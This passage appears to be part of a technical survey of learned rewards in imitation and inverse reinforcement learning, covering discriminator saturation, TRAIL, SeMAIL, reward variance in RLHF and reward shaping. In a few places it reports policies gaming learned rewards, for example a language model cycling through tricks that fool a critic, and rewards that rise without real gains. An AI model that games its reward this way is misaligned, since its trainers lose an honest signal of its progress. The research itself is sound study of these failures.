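Long answers can have causes other than survival bias. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a model on a fixed learned reward, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Their reward gave answer length an explicit positive weight, so the model gained directly from longer answers. When they kept updating the reward during training, the average stayed near 648 tokens, because the updates could change the weight on length. GAIL's discriminator also updates throughout training, but this does not remove survival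 bias because no update can make −log(1 − D) negative.

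## Rewards that stop telling better behaviour from worse

A policy improves by shifting towards whichever of its own attempts scored higher. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert from the learner, and it can do this perfectly without ranking the learner's attempts. Suppose it gives every frame from the expert a D of 0.999 and every frame from the learner a D of 0.001, whether the robot is holding the ball or waving an empty gripper. The discriminator is 100% accurate, but the learner gets the same reward for both behaviours, so the reward can't guide it towards the better one.

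A learned reward is *uninformative* if it gives nearly equal scores to the learner's better and worse attempts. Such a reward gives the learner little guidance, unlike the basketball reward, which pushed the robot towards the wrong behaviour.

### Differences that the formula shrinks

In a milder case, the discriminator still ranks the attempts correctly but has *saturated*, meaning its outputs are all very close to 0 or 1. Suppose a poor attempt has a D of 0.001 and a better one has a D of 0.002, so the better one has twice the odds of being the expert's. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), rises by only 0.001, while AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), rises by 0.69. In the middle of the range, where doubling the odds takes D from 0.5 to 0.67, GAIL's reward rises by 0.41.

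A difference of 0.001 doesn't necessarily stop the robot from learning, because many training algorithms rescale rewards before using them. But rescaling also magnifies all other variation. If changes in the lighting move D between 0.001 and 0.02, they change GAIL's reward by up to 19 times as much as the better attempt did, both before and after rescaling. A different reward formula can't help either if D doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour.

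### How irrelevant details take over

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain how a discriminator can stop distinguishing better behaviour from worse. At the start of training, the learner behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can recognise it either by its behaviour or by incidental details of the scene. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes a worse clue while the incidental details remain as good a clue as before, so the discriminator relies on them more and more. The learner often can't change these details, such as the colour of its gripper or where the spare blocks were when the episode began.

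An invented example shows the size of the effect. An expert holds a cube in 90% of its frames. A shadow unrelated to the cube happens to appear in 95% of the expert's frames but only 5% of the learner's. The table shows how much more reward an ideal discriminator gives the learner for holding the cube than for not holding it when there is no shadow, as in 95% of the learner's frames.

| Reward formula | Learner holds the cube in 10% of frames | Learner holds the cube in 80% of frames |
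|---|---|---|
| GAIL, discriminator can't see the shadow | 2.20 | 0.35 |
| GAIL, discriminator sees the shadow | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| AIRL, with or without the shadow | 4.39 | 0.81 |

As with the key in GAIL's training, the advantage of holding the cube shrinks in every row as the learner catches up with the expert. With the shadow, however, GAIL's reward for holding the cube almost vanishes while the learner can still improve.

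AIRL's formula is unaffected because, when the clues are unrelated, the ideal discriminator's log-odds are a sum with a separate term for each clue. A real network may not keep the term for the cube. Once an irrelevant detail separates expert from learner perfectly, information about the cube no longer improves the classification, so further training does little to preserve that term.

### Making the discriminator forget

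TRAIL, the method Żołna and colleagues propose, changes GAIL in two ways. The main change uses *constraining sets*, two collections of frames, one from the expert and one from the learner, that differ only in irrelevant details. The sets contain the first ten frames of each episode, before the expert or the learner has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart, it must be using differences unrelated to the task.

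Let G be the usual measure of how well the discriminator classifies frames, the sum of log D over the expert's frames and log(1 − D) over the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − G(early frames),

where the second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Training on those frames then runs in reverse, so the discriminator unlearns whatever gave them away. Nobody has to list the irrelevant details in advance.

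The other change, *early stopping*, cuts the learner's practice episodes short when they start to go well. TRAIL restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. Successful behaviour then remains rare in the learner's data and common in the expert's, so it still helps the discriminator distinguish the two.

Constraining sets only remove differences that show up in the early frames, so they would miss one that appears later, such as a change in lighting halfway through the demonstrations. Frames from a robot moving at random in both the expert's setting and the learner's worked about as well as early frames, but collecting them requires access to the expert's setting.

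### Tests with spare blocks and a different gripper

Żołna and colleagues trained two simulated robot arms from camera images. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm. The researchers used the true reward only to judge the results. It was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

In the most revealing test, the arm had to lift a red cube while two spare blocks lay nearby. The table gives the best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs. *Augmentation* means randomly distorting the images, for instance by cropping them or changing their brightness, to make them harder for the discriminator to memorise.

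| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift the cube, no augmentation | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lift the cube, spare blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |
| Lift the cube, spare blocks present, no augmentation | about 5 | about 10 |

Two blocks the robot didn't need to touch ruined GAIL's results, even with early stopping. TRAIL was unaffected only with augmentation, so constraining sets alone were not enough.

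Two further checks support the explanation. GAIL's discriminator output a D close to 1 for the demonstrations it was trained on, but classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's. It had memorised the block positions in the original 100. When Żołna and colleagues started the learner's episodes with block positions taken from those demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the learner from the expert, GAIL did much better. This second check is especially convincing because it changes only the suspected cause.

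General-purpose regularisation did not solve the problem. Spectral normalisation, a common method, helped slightly but still failed when spare blocks were present. Żołna and colleagues point out that a discriminator needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the robot is lifting one, so making it less sensitive to all block positions would also remove useful information.

They also changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and training. GAIL with early stopping did worse at lifting, while TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrators. With both the new colour and the spare blocks, GAIL never began to improve. TRAIL took longer than before but eventually outperformed behavioural cloning, which the change of colour did not affect.

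### When the learned reward beats the true one

The four main tasks were lifting, stacking, stacking with a banana and inserting a block, with no deliberate differences between expert and learner. TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four. GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at insertion, while behavioural cloning only partly learned to lift.

Żołna and colleagues also trained an agent on the true reward, using the same learning algorithm and storing the demonstrations alongside the agent's own experience. This agent solved only the lifting task. The true reward was almost always zero, so it gave the agent little help in finding a solution. TRAIL's reward, which was learned from recordings, gave feedback long before the robot succeeded and was much more useful for training on the other three tasks.

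The benefit depends on how well the learned reward separates the agent's better attempts from its worse ones. Żołna and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a reward of 1 for every frame in the demonstrations and 0 for every frame of its own, as a perfect but uninformative discriminator would. This agent reached about half of TRAIL's score at lifting, and less than 5 out of 200 with the spare blocks. The agent probably learned to lift at all because the algorithm also replays the demonstrations, which let it learn that states like the expert's were valuable.

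### Moving backgrounds

Early frames are less useful if the irrelevant part of the scene keeps changing. In *SeMAIL*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) put videos of driving cars behind simulated robots, with different videos for the expert and the learner. The discriminator could then recognise the learner by its background alone.

SeMAIL assumes that the relevant part of the image responds to the robot's actions and that everything else changes independently of them. It trains one model to predict the part that depends on actions and another to predict the rest, and the discriminator receives only what the first model extracts. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

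| Method | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MAIL, which has a single model of the whole scene | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DisentanGAIL, which limits what image features reveal about their source | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.47 |
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SeMAIL, background model not trained to redraw the whole image | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

V-MAIL learned almost nothing. On the cheetah task, its discriminator gave the learner's behaviour a probability near zero, while SeMAIL's gave it a probability near 0.5. These scores fit Wan and colleagues' explanation, but they don't by themselves prove that the reward was flat, because AIRL's formula can turn small probabilities into large differences in reward. In a car-racing game, V-MAIL did well early in training and then got worse. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the discriminator picking up irrelevant parts of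 the image. Żołna and colleagues describe the same order of events.

The remedy is less reliable than TRAIL's results on robot arms might suggest. No method in the table did well on all three tasks. Removing one component of SeMAIL more than doubled its score on the walking robot but halved its score on the cheetah. SeMAIL's assumption would also fail for the gripper's colour, because the gripper moves with the robot's actions and so counts as relevant.

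### Reward variance and training speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training extremely slow. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a frozen reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that training speed also depends on the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the rewards vary across the language model's answers to the same prompt.

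Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts, measured for the policy at the start of training. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3).

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for departing from the original policy, the maximum answer length and the network. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned reward. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. Earlier work showed that the slope of the training objective shrinks as the variance of the current policy's rewards falls. Razin and colleagues add that the slope can't recover quickly, because the quantities that control how fast it changes shrink too.

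Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, A and B, and picks the better one, A, with probability p. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A. If the rewards for A and B differ by d, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)d², and the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p)d.

Suppose one reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and another scores them at 0.501 and 0.500. Both are 100% accurate. When p is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 under the first model and 0.00000025 under the second, and the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.00025. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore takes a thousand times as long with the second model. The theorem's minimum rises by a factor of only 100, so the real slowdown can be much larger than the bound implies.

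Multiplying the second model's rewards by 1,000 would solve the problem here. Scaling wouldn't help if most of the reward's range were taken up by answers the policy never gives, as happens when a discriminator separates expert from learner but hardly distinguishes the learner's own attempts. The variance can also be low because the policy almost never finds the better answer, as with a correct but sparse reward.

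Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate reward only needs to score one good answer much higher than all the others, even if it ranks the rest wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and it covers only the time needed for a given improvement. An inaccurate reward is more likely to make the policy worse if training continues for long enough.

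### Testing accurate rewards with little variance

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of answers from the language model they would later train and answers from other sources. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they used each to train the language model, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

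| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the model's own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the less accurate reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

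After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model being trained. The theory predicts this, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers but similar scores to another's.

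### Language models and critics that call a tie

A discriminator trained on expert answers can also leave a language model with no reward differences to learn from. Three recent methods of this kind use GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the comparison has no effect on the policy.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed this kind of stall in *Escaping the Verifier*. They train one language model to play two roles. The policy answers questions, and the *critic* compares the policy's answer with an expert's and either tries to choose which one is the expert's or declares a tie. On maths problems, the critic gets a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for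 a tie.

The critic normally writes out its reasoning before it decides. When Cai and colleagues removed this step, it declared a tie every time, and learning stalled. The ties are unsurprising, because a critic that can't tell the answers apart gets 0.55 by declaring a tie and only 0.5 on average by guessing. When it always declares a tie, every answer earns the policy 0.6, so the reward variance is zero.

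Training also failed when Cai and colleagues removed the *replay buffer*, a store of old answers that the critic keeps training on. After about 300 steps, the critic's rewards began to swing sharply. The researchers think the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had learned to detect and then forgotten. Eventually the critic defaulted to declaring ties, and progress stopped.

On a set of maths problems, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.6% before training and 41.3% after training with the complete method. Training without the critic's reasoning gave 35.9%, and training without the replay buffer gave 35.4%. Both scores are about the same as the 35.7% from ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answers.

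The complete method trained steadily on maths. On a number puzzle it reached 54.4%, close to the 57.7% from training with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The gap was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder maths problems, at 57.5% against 66.2%. In poetry writing, rewards swung up and down even with the replay buffer, although quality improved overall. Some declines have other causes, since a larger model got worse during training on the number puzzle with both the complete method and the verifier.

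### Recognising the style instead of the reasoning

The problem with the spare blocks also occurs in written solutions, because a discriminator can often recognise an expert's text by its formatting. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) found this on school maths problems in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 31% of the problems when the discriminator only separated the expert's solutions from the model's.

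Fanconi and colleagues then counted the model's own solution as a good example whenever its final answer matched the expert's. The success rate rose to 56%, and the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples raised the correlation to 0.54 and made the reward depend less on format. Like constraining sets, these changes give the good and bad examples the same style, so style can no longer be used to tell them apart. However, for a maths problem with one right answer, matching the expert's answer is almost the same as passing a verifier, so part of the improvement may come from checking correctness.

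Fanconi and colleagues' discriminator can score every token or only the finished solution. On the same problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had a success rate of 85.8% with a single score at the end, 38.4% with a score for every token, and 70.1% with fine-tuning on the expert's solutions. They attribute the poor result with per-token scores to the discriminator's errors in scoring individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. Another model scored about 90% either way. In some runs on harder questions, the learned reward kept rising without a lasting gain in correct answers, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the problem.

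### Why a nearly useless classifier can be a good judge

A discriminator can also classify barely better than chance and still give a very informative reward. Suppose a language model answers 90% of multiplication problems correctly and the reference answers are all correct. A perfect discriminator can't distinguish the model's correct answers from the references, so it gives both a D of about 0.53 and wrong answers a D of 0. Its accuracy is only 55%, but it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

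*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports this pattern on four-digit multiplication. As the model improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, but its scores still tracked how far off the answers were. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the model, the training program skips the judge's updates whenever the judge's recent accuracy is above a set threshold.

The size of the judge made a large difference. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the judge's size in billions of parameters in brackets.

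| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply four-digit numbers | 86.1 (0.6) | 94.9 (4) | 93.8 |
| Solve a number puzzle in code | 71.8 (1.7) | 87.8 (32) | 85.8 |
| Work out a molecule's formula | 77.3 (8) | 81.6 (32) | 67.9 |

On the number puzzle, performance levelled off or got worse when training with smaller judges, but kept improving with larger ones. The comparison with the verifier somewhat favours the judges, because their runs lasted longer. On the molecule task, training with the judge improved performance faster than training with the verifier, probably because the verifier gives every answer in a group the same reward when all of them are wrong, whereas the judge can still prefer some wrong answers to others. Fine-tuning on the reference answers did better than either method on that task, reaching 94.5%.

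Training was less stable when the model had to write abstracts for research grants from their titles. Its ability to fool other language models kept dropping and recovering, even though the setup included a judge with 235 billion parameters, a replay buffer and a smoothed copy of the judge to supply the rewards. By the end, human readers with biomedical training mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% at the start.

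## Rewards that are correct but too hard to search for

Even if a reward ranks every policy correctly, a learner may have almost no chance of finding the best one. Suppose a learner gets one point for finishing a long task and nothing otherwise. This reward describes success exactly, but a learner that never finishes scores zero on every attempt and can't tell which attempt came closest.

### Shaping a reward

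Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to make a reward easier to learn from without changing which policies are optimal. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′, where h(s) is called the potential of s. AIRL uses this kind of shaping.

To see why this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, add up the extra terms over a run of three steps, with the usual discounting:

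[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] = γ³h(s₃) − h(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a run of T steps adds γ^T h(s_T) − h(s₀). If h is zero wherever a run can end, only −h(s₀) is left, which doesn't depend on the policy.

A detour doesn't affect the total either, so shaping can't create the kind of profitable loop that GAIL's reward formula does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added term that depends on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in at least one environment.

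### A corridor with five cells

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor and can move left or right. Stepping into cell 5, the goal, earns a true reward of 1 and ends the run. With gamma at 0.9, the highest possible return is 0.73 from cell 1, 0.81 from cell 2, 0.9 from cell 3 and 1 from cell 4. These numbers make up the *optimal value function*. The table compares the true reward with two shaped versions, one using this function as the potential and one using its negative.

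| Step | Plain reward | Potential = optimal value | Potential = minus optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 4, into the goal | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Left from cell 1, against the wall | 0 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Under the plain reward, an agent in the first three cells gets no feedback. If it moves at random, it takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. With the optimal value as the potential, moving right is better than moving left in every cell, so an agent that looks only one step ahead walks straight to the goal. With the negative potential, the same agent stays at the left wall, although the best policy is still to walk to the goal.

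However, computing the optimal value function requires solving the task first, so in practice a designer has to guess a potential. A bad guess can mislead the learner early in training. In the key-and-door task, for example, a potential that rises towards the door would penalise the agent's first step towards the key.

### Why the IRL objective can't prefer an easy reward

In the game between reward and policy, the score of a reward f is J(expert, f) − J(π, f), the expert's return minus the learner's. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the score stays the same.

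For example, suppose the learner in the corridor steps right, steps back and then walks to the goal. The expert's return is 0.73 under the plain reward, 0 under the helpful version and 1.46 under the misleading one. The learner's returns are 0.59, −0.14 and 1.32. The gap is 0.14 under all three, so the objective does not favour the helpful reward, which an agent could learn from in a few steps, over the misleading one, which drives it into the wall.

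Ng and Russell raised this problem in 2000, when they asked whether IRL algorithms could be designed to recover "easy" reward functions. Penalties on the size or steepness of the reward can help choose among rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well, but they don't measure how fast a policy will learn. A later method, EvIL, searches separately for a shaping term that helps learning.

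### A million leaves

The corridor is easy to search, because an agent that wanders in it eventually reaches the goal. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a much harder search, in which an agent goes down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each junction. The expert always goes left, and the true reward is one point at the leftmost leaf. In each round of the game, the reward player puts one point on the expert's leaf and another on a random leaf.

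A tree with 20 steps has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves. A learner that tries a new leaf in every episode needs about half a million episodes on average to find a particular one, and about 350,000 to find the first of the two. Half the time, it finds the random leaf first. The reward player can then move the extra point elsewhere, and the search starts again. Each additional step in the task doubles these numbers.

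The true reward on its own would be just as hard to find. If it were shaped using the optimal value as a potential, with no discounting, the learner would lose a point immediately at its first wrong turn and would reach the expert's leaf after at most 20 wrong turns.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) used a similar tree to prove that, for the standard IRL algorithms, there are tasks with T steps and A actions where reaching at least half of the best return takes on the order of A^T interactions. They find this odd, because IRL replaces the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert with the harder problem of reinforcement learning, which it has to solve repeatedly. Behavioural cloning would immediately copy the path to the leaf from the recordings, but IRL uses them only to train the reward, not to guide the search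 for a policy.

The tree is a worst case, but experiments have come close to it. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested earlier methods that learn by practising in the environment, and all of them scored zero on the large mazes.

### Starting from the expert's states

To shorten the search, Swamy and colleagues let the learner start its practice runs from states in the demonstrations. One version first places the learner at the last junction on the expert's path, where one of the two actions leads straight to the reward. Once the learner has settled that choice, it starts one junction earlier, and so on back to the top of the tree. In the 20-step tree, this takes about 40 trials, two at each junction. More generally, Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions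 needed for each stage grows with the cube of the task's length instead of exponentially.

Starting the learner from the expert's states also weakens the guarantee on its final policy. The worst-case gap in return between learner and expert grows with T², as it does for cloning, because the learner may not see the states that its own mistakes lead to.

A learner that starts from the expert's states and plays out the rest of the run can still do much better than cloning, because it practises with its own later behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a point for each of 100 steps it spends in the top two of three rows. The expert stays in the middle row. The learner's policy has a 10% chance of slipping down a row on the second step and goes straight after that. A cloned policy copies the expert's first step and loses about 9.9 points on average. A learner that plays out the rest of the run finds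 that it should move up first, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle row.

Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, starts some or all runs from expert states and any others from the normal start. They tested two variants, one using expert states for half of the runs and one using them for every run, on three simulated walking and running tasks and two large AntMaze tasks. Both variants found good policies much faster than standard IRL on four of the five tasks. The first worked best for walking and running, and the second worked best in the mazes.

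In the maze runs, FILTER also trained its policy on the expert's recorded actions, so the results don't show what the expert states achieved by themselves. When Ren and colleagues ran FILTER without this extra data, it was among the methods that scored zero.

The method also requires a way to put the learner into any recorded state. Many simulators allow this, and a language model only has to be given the beginning of an expert's answer. But Wu and colleagues point out that a real robot can't be started in some states, such as halfway through a backflip.

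### Mixing the expert's data into training

Ren and colleagues avoid resets by training the learner on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's. With this approach, called *hybrid training*, the learner can estimate the value of the rewarded path even if it has never followed that path.

Their theory explains why this can be enough. The learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards that come up during training, rather than find the best policy for each one. The final gap in true return is then at most the learner's average shortfall plus a term that shrinks as the reward player improves. In the tree, the learner can therefore ignore the random leaf.

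Ren and colleagues built two methods on this idea. HyPE trains directly on the mixed data. HyPER uses the data to fit a model of the environment, then trains inside that model, where it can start from any state. On four simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions to make the tasks harder, both approached the expert's performance faster than the alternatives, including FILTER. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the environment, compared with a million for the others.

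In the large mazes, HyPE made progress but didn't match behavioural cloning. It overtook cloning only when Ren and colleagues added expert resets. HyPER beat cloning and used no resets in the real environment. It reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed.

HyPER depends on an accurate model. With five demonstrations instead of 64, it did poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free methods. In the mazes, Ren and colleagues trained the model on 80,000 recorded steps beforehand, because smaller samples contained very little data from parts of the maze. HyPE doesn't need a model, but the proof that it saves interactions relies on strong assumptions about the task and the value estimates.

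*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a related method that also adds the expert's steps to the learner's data. When the method estimates the value of an expert state, it uses the expert's next action instead of the learner's choice, which may still be poor. It too sped up learning on standard simulated robots.

Wu and colleagues tested a learner on four robots, with and without the added expert data. Without the data, it reached 90% of the expert's return on only one robot before training stopped, and took 331 iterations to do so. With the data, it reached that level on all four, in 140 to 299 iterations.

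They argue, however, that the data don't solve the problem of the tree. Even if the reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard learner has to try the other paths to find out that they are bad.

### Assuming the worst about untried actions

Wu and colleagues therefore use *pessimism*, which gives low value estimates to actions that the data don't cover. They borrow it from offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on stored data and can overestimate the value of actions missing from that data.

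In the tree, no demonstration includes a right turn. A pessimistic learner gives turning right the lowest possible value, which is −10 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and gamma is 0.9. It therefore goes left at every junction without visiting the other leaves. After each round, the learner runs its policy and adds the results to its data, so it can also learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

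The next table gives the number of iterations until a policy stayed above 90% of the expert's return for five iterations in a row, averaged over three or four training runs. The first row is standard reinforcement learning with the expert's data mixed in, and the other rows are pessimistic algorithms.

| Algorithm used to train the policy | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
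| SAC (not pessimistic) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimism usually helped a lot, but IQL and LB-SAC were slower than the standard learner on HalfCheetah, and AWAC's small lead on Hopper is well within the variation between runs. The choice of algorithm matters almost as much as the use of pessimism. Algorithms that learned faster from stored data also tended to work better within IRL (correlation 0.61).

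The clearest result comes from a small U-shaped AntMaze, where CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, cloning reached 74% and the standard learner reached only 21%, even though it also had the expert's data. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that adding data isn't enough when the search is hard. CQL also beat cloning on HalfCheetah when each step had a 1% chance of a random action, reaching 107% of the expert's performance while cloning reached 78%.

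Wu and colleagues haven't tested the method on real robots. They also warn that pessimism may be wrong for a learner that can't copy the expert and has to reach the goal another way. In that case, a low estimate for everything the expert didn't do would discourage the only behaviour that works.

### When the learner can't do what the expert does

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. The situation is common in robotics because a robot may have weaker joints than the person it copies, or lack the person's sense of touch.

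Starting from the expert's states can waste practice in two ways. The learner may be unable to reach a state by itself, like a robot that can finish a backflip from halfway but can't get to halfway. Or it may reach the state but be unable to carry on as the expert did. For example, it might bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to push it in.

Without further assumptions, no method can be efficient here. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapt an earlier result showing that the number of queries to the expert or the environment must grow in proportion to the number of policies the learner could choose from, which can be as large as 2^T. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert how good any action is. If the learner knows how the environment works, a reasonable number of demonstrations is enough for a tournament between policies to find a nearly optimal one. But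 the tournament compares every pair of policies, which means about half a trillion comparisons for a million policies.

Their own method, GUITAR, is efficient if the learner's limitations aren't too costly. With unlimited demonstrations from the expert, its guarantee is

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|R|/n).

Here ε is the error left by the policy search, |R| is the number of possible rewards and n is the number of times the reward has been updated. More training shrinks the second and third terms. The first term stays because ε_Π measures how far the best improvement available to the learner falls short of the best that any action could bring at the expert's states, in the worst case over all rewards and current policies. If ε_Π is 0.02 in a task of 100 steps with up to one point per step, this term allows a permanent loss of 2 points.

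GUITAR can also use recordings from a similar robot, even an unskilled one, to start practice runs from states the learner can reach. These recordings help if they cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues blocked the expert's route through a small AntMaze, so the learner had to find a different way round. Of the methods that practised in the environment, only GUITAR solved the maze. FILTER kept starting the learner in places it could never reach. In a second maze, where a time limit cut the learner off halfway, GUITAR's advantage over FILTER was smaller.

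They also altered the robots' joint ranges and made some body parts up to 50% larger than the expert's. The expert's states no longer fitted the learner's body, so FILTER couldn't run. GUITAR learned faster than standard IRL, and cloning did poorly throughout.

In these main tests, however, the extra recordings came from the best policy that the learner could carry out, so someone had already solved the task for that body. The results show that starting in the right places helps, but not how to find those places for a new robot. The theory also doesn't account for whether a policy can recover from a mistake, which matters most in tasks where one mistake is final.

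### Learning from dead ends

A robot that pushes an object off a table can no longer push it to the target. In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this a *trap state*, meaning that every action from it leads to another trap state and none leads to the goal. A reward given only for reaching the goal is zero both in a trap state and on the way to success, and successful demonstrations never show trap states.

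Li and colleagues start with successful demonstrations, train a policy and then sort its practice runs into successes and failures. Each state at step t of a successful run gets the label w(t), and each state at step t of a failed run gets −w(t), where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1))^t.

The weight is close to 0 at the start of a run and reaches 1 at the end, and α sets how late it rises. In a ten-step run with α = 0.5, it is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and its output becomes the reward for the next round of training. The learner therefore gets feedback throughout a run, with the strongest penalties near the places where earlier attempts ended badly.

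The table gives average returns on five of the eight tasks. The two trap mazes contain dead ends, and the Panda tasks use a simulated robot arm.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL | Maximum entropy IRL | TW-CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 138.6 | 208.2 | 161.3 | 273.1 |
| First trap maze | 159.1 | 160.2 | 129.7 | 253.1 |
| Second trap maze | 113.9 | 49.0 | 77.9 | 201.3 |
| Panda, reach a target | −46.5 | −10.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
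| Panda, push an object | −99.0 | −97.4 | −96.5 | −34.9 |

TW-CRL had the highest average on seven of the eight tasks and practically tied on the eighth. In the first trap maze, the older methods gave high rewards only along the demonstrated path, while TW-CRL's learner found a shortcut that none of the demonstrations took.

The comparison isn't quite even, because TW-CRL uses labels showing which practice runs succeeded and the three other methods in the table don't. In a task with a single reward at the goal, those labels are almost the true reward. Li and colleagues tested whether the labels help. In both trap mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations did worse than versions of TW-CRL that used only successes or only failures, and the full method did best. Replacing the weights with a constant +1 or −1 also slowed learning.

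TW-CRL's reward isn't a shaping term, so the proof that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply, and the reward could change which policy is best. The method also assumes that every failed run ends in a trap, which is false if the learner runs out of time.

In the corridor, suppose a successful run passes through cell 4, next to the goal, after three steps, and a failed run is in cell 4 when time runs out after ten. With α = 0.5, the labels for that cell are 0.07 and −1, which average −0.47. The starting cell is labelled 0 at the beginning of both runs, so the learned reward can be lower in cell 4 than at the start. The goal still has a positive label, which a learner that plans far enough ahead can use.

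For tasks without a clear success or failure, Li and colleagues count a run as successful if its total reward passes a threshold. A designer who has only demonstrations and can't score new runs couldn't apply that rule.

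## Learned rewards that fail when a new policy is trained on them

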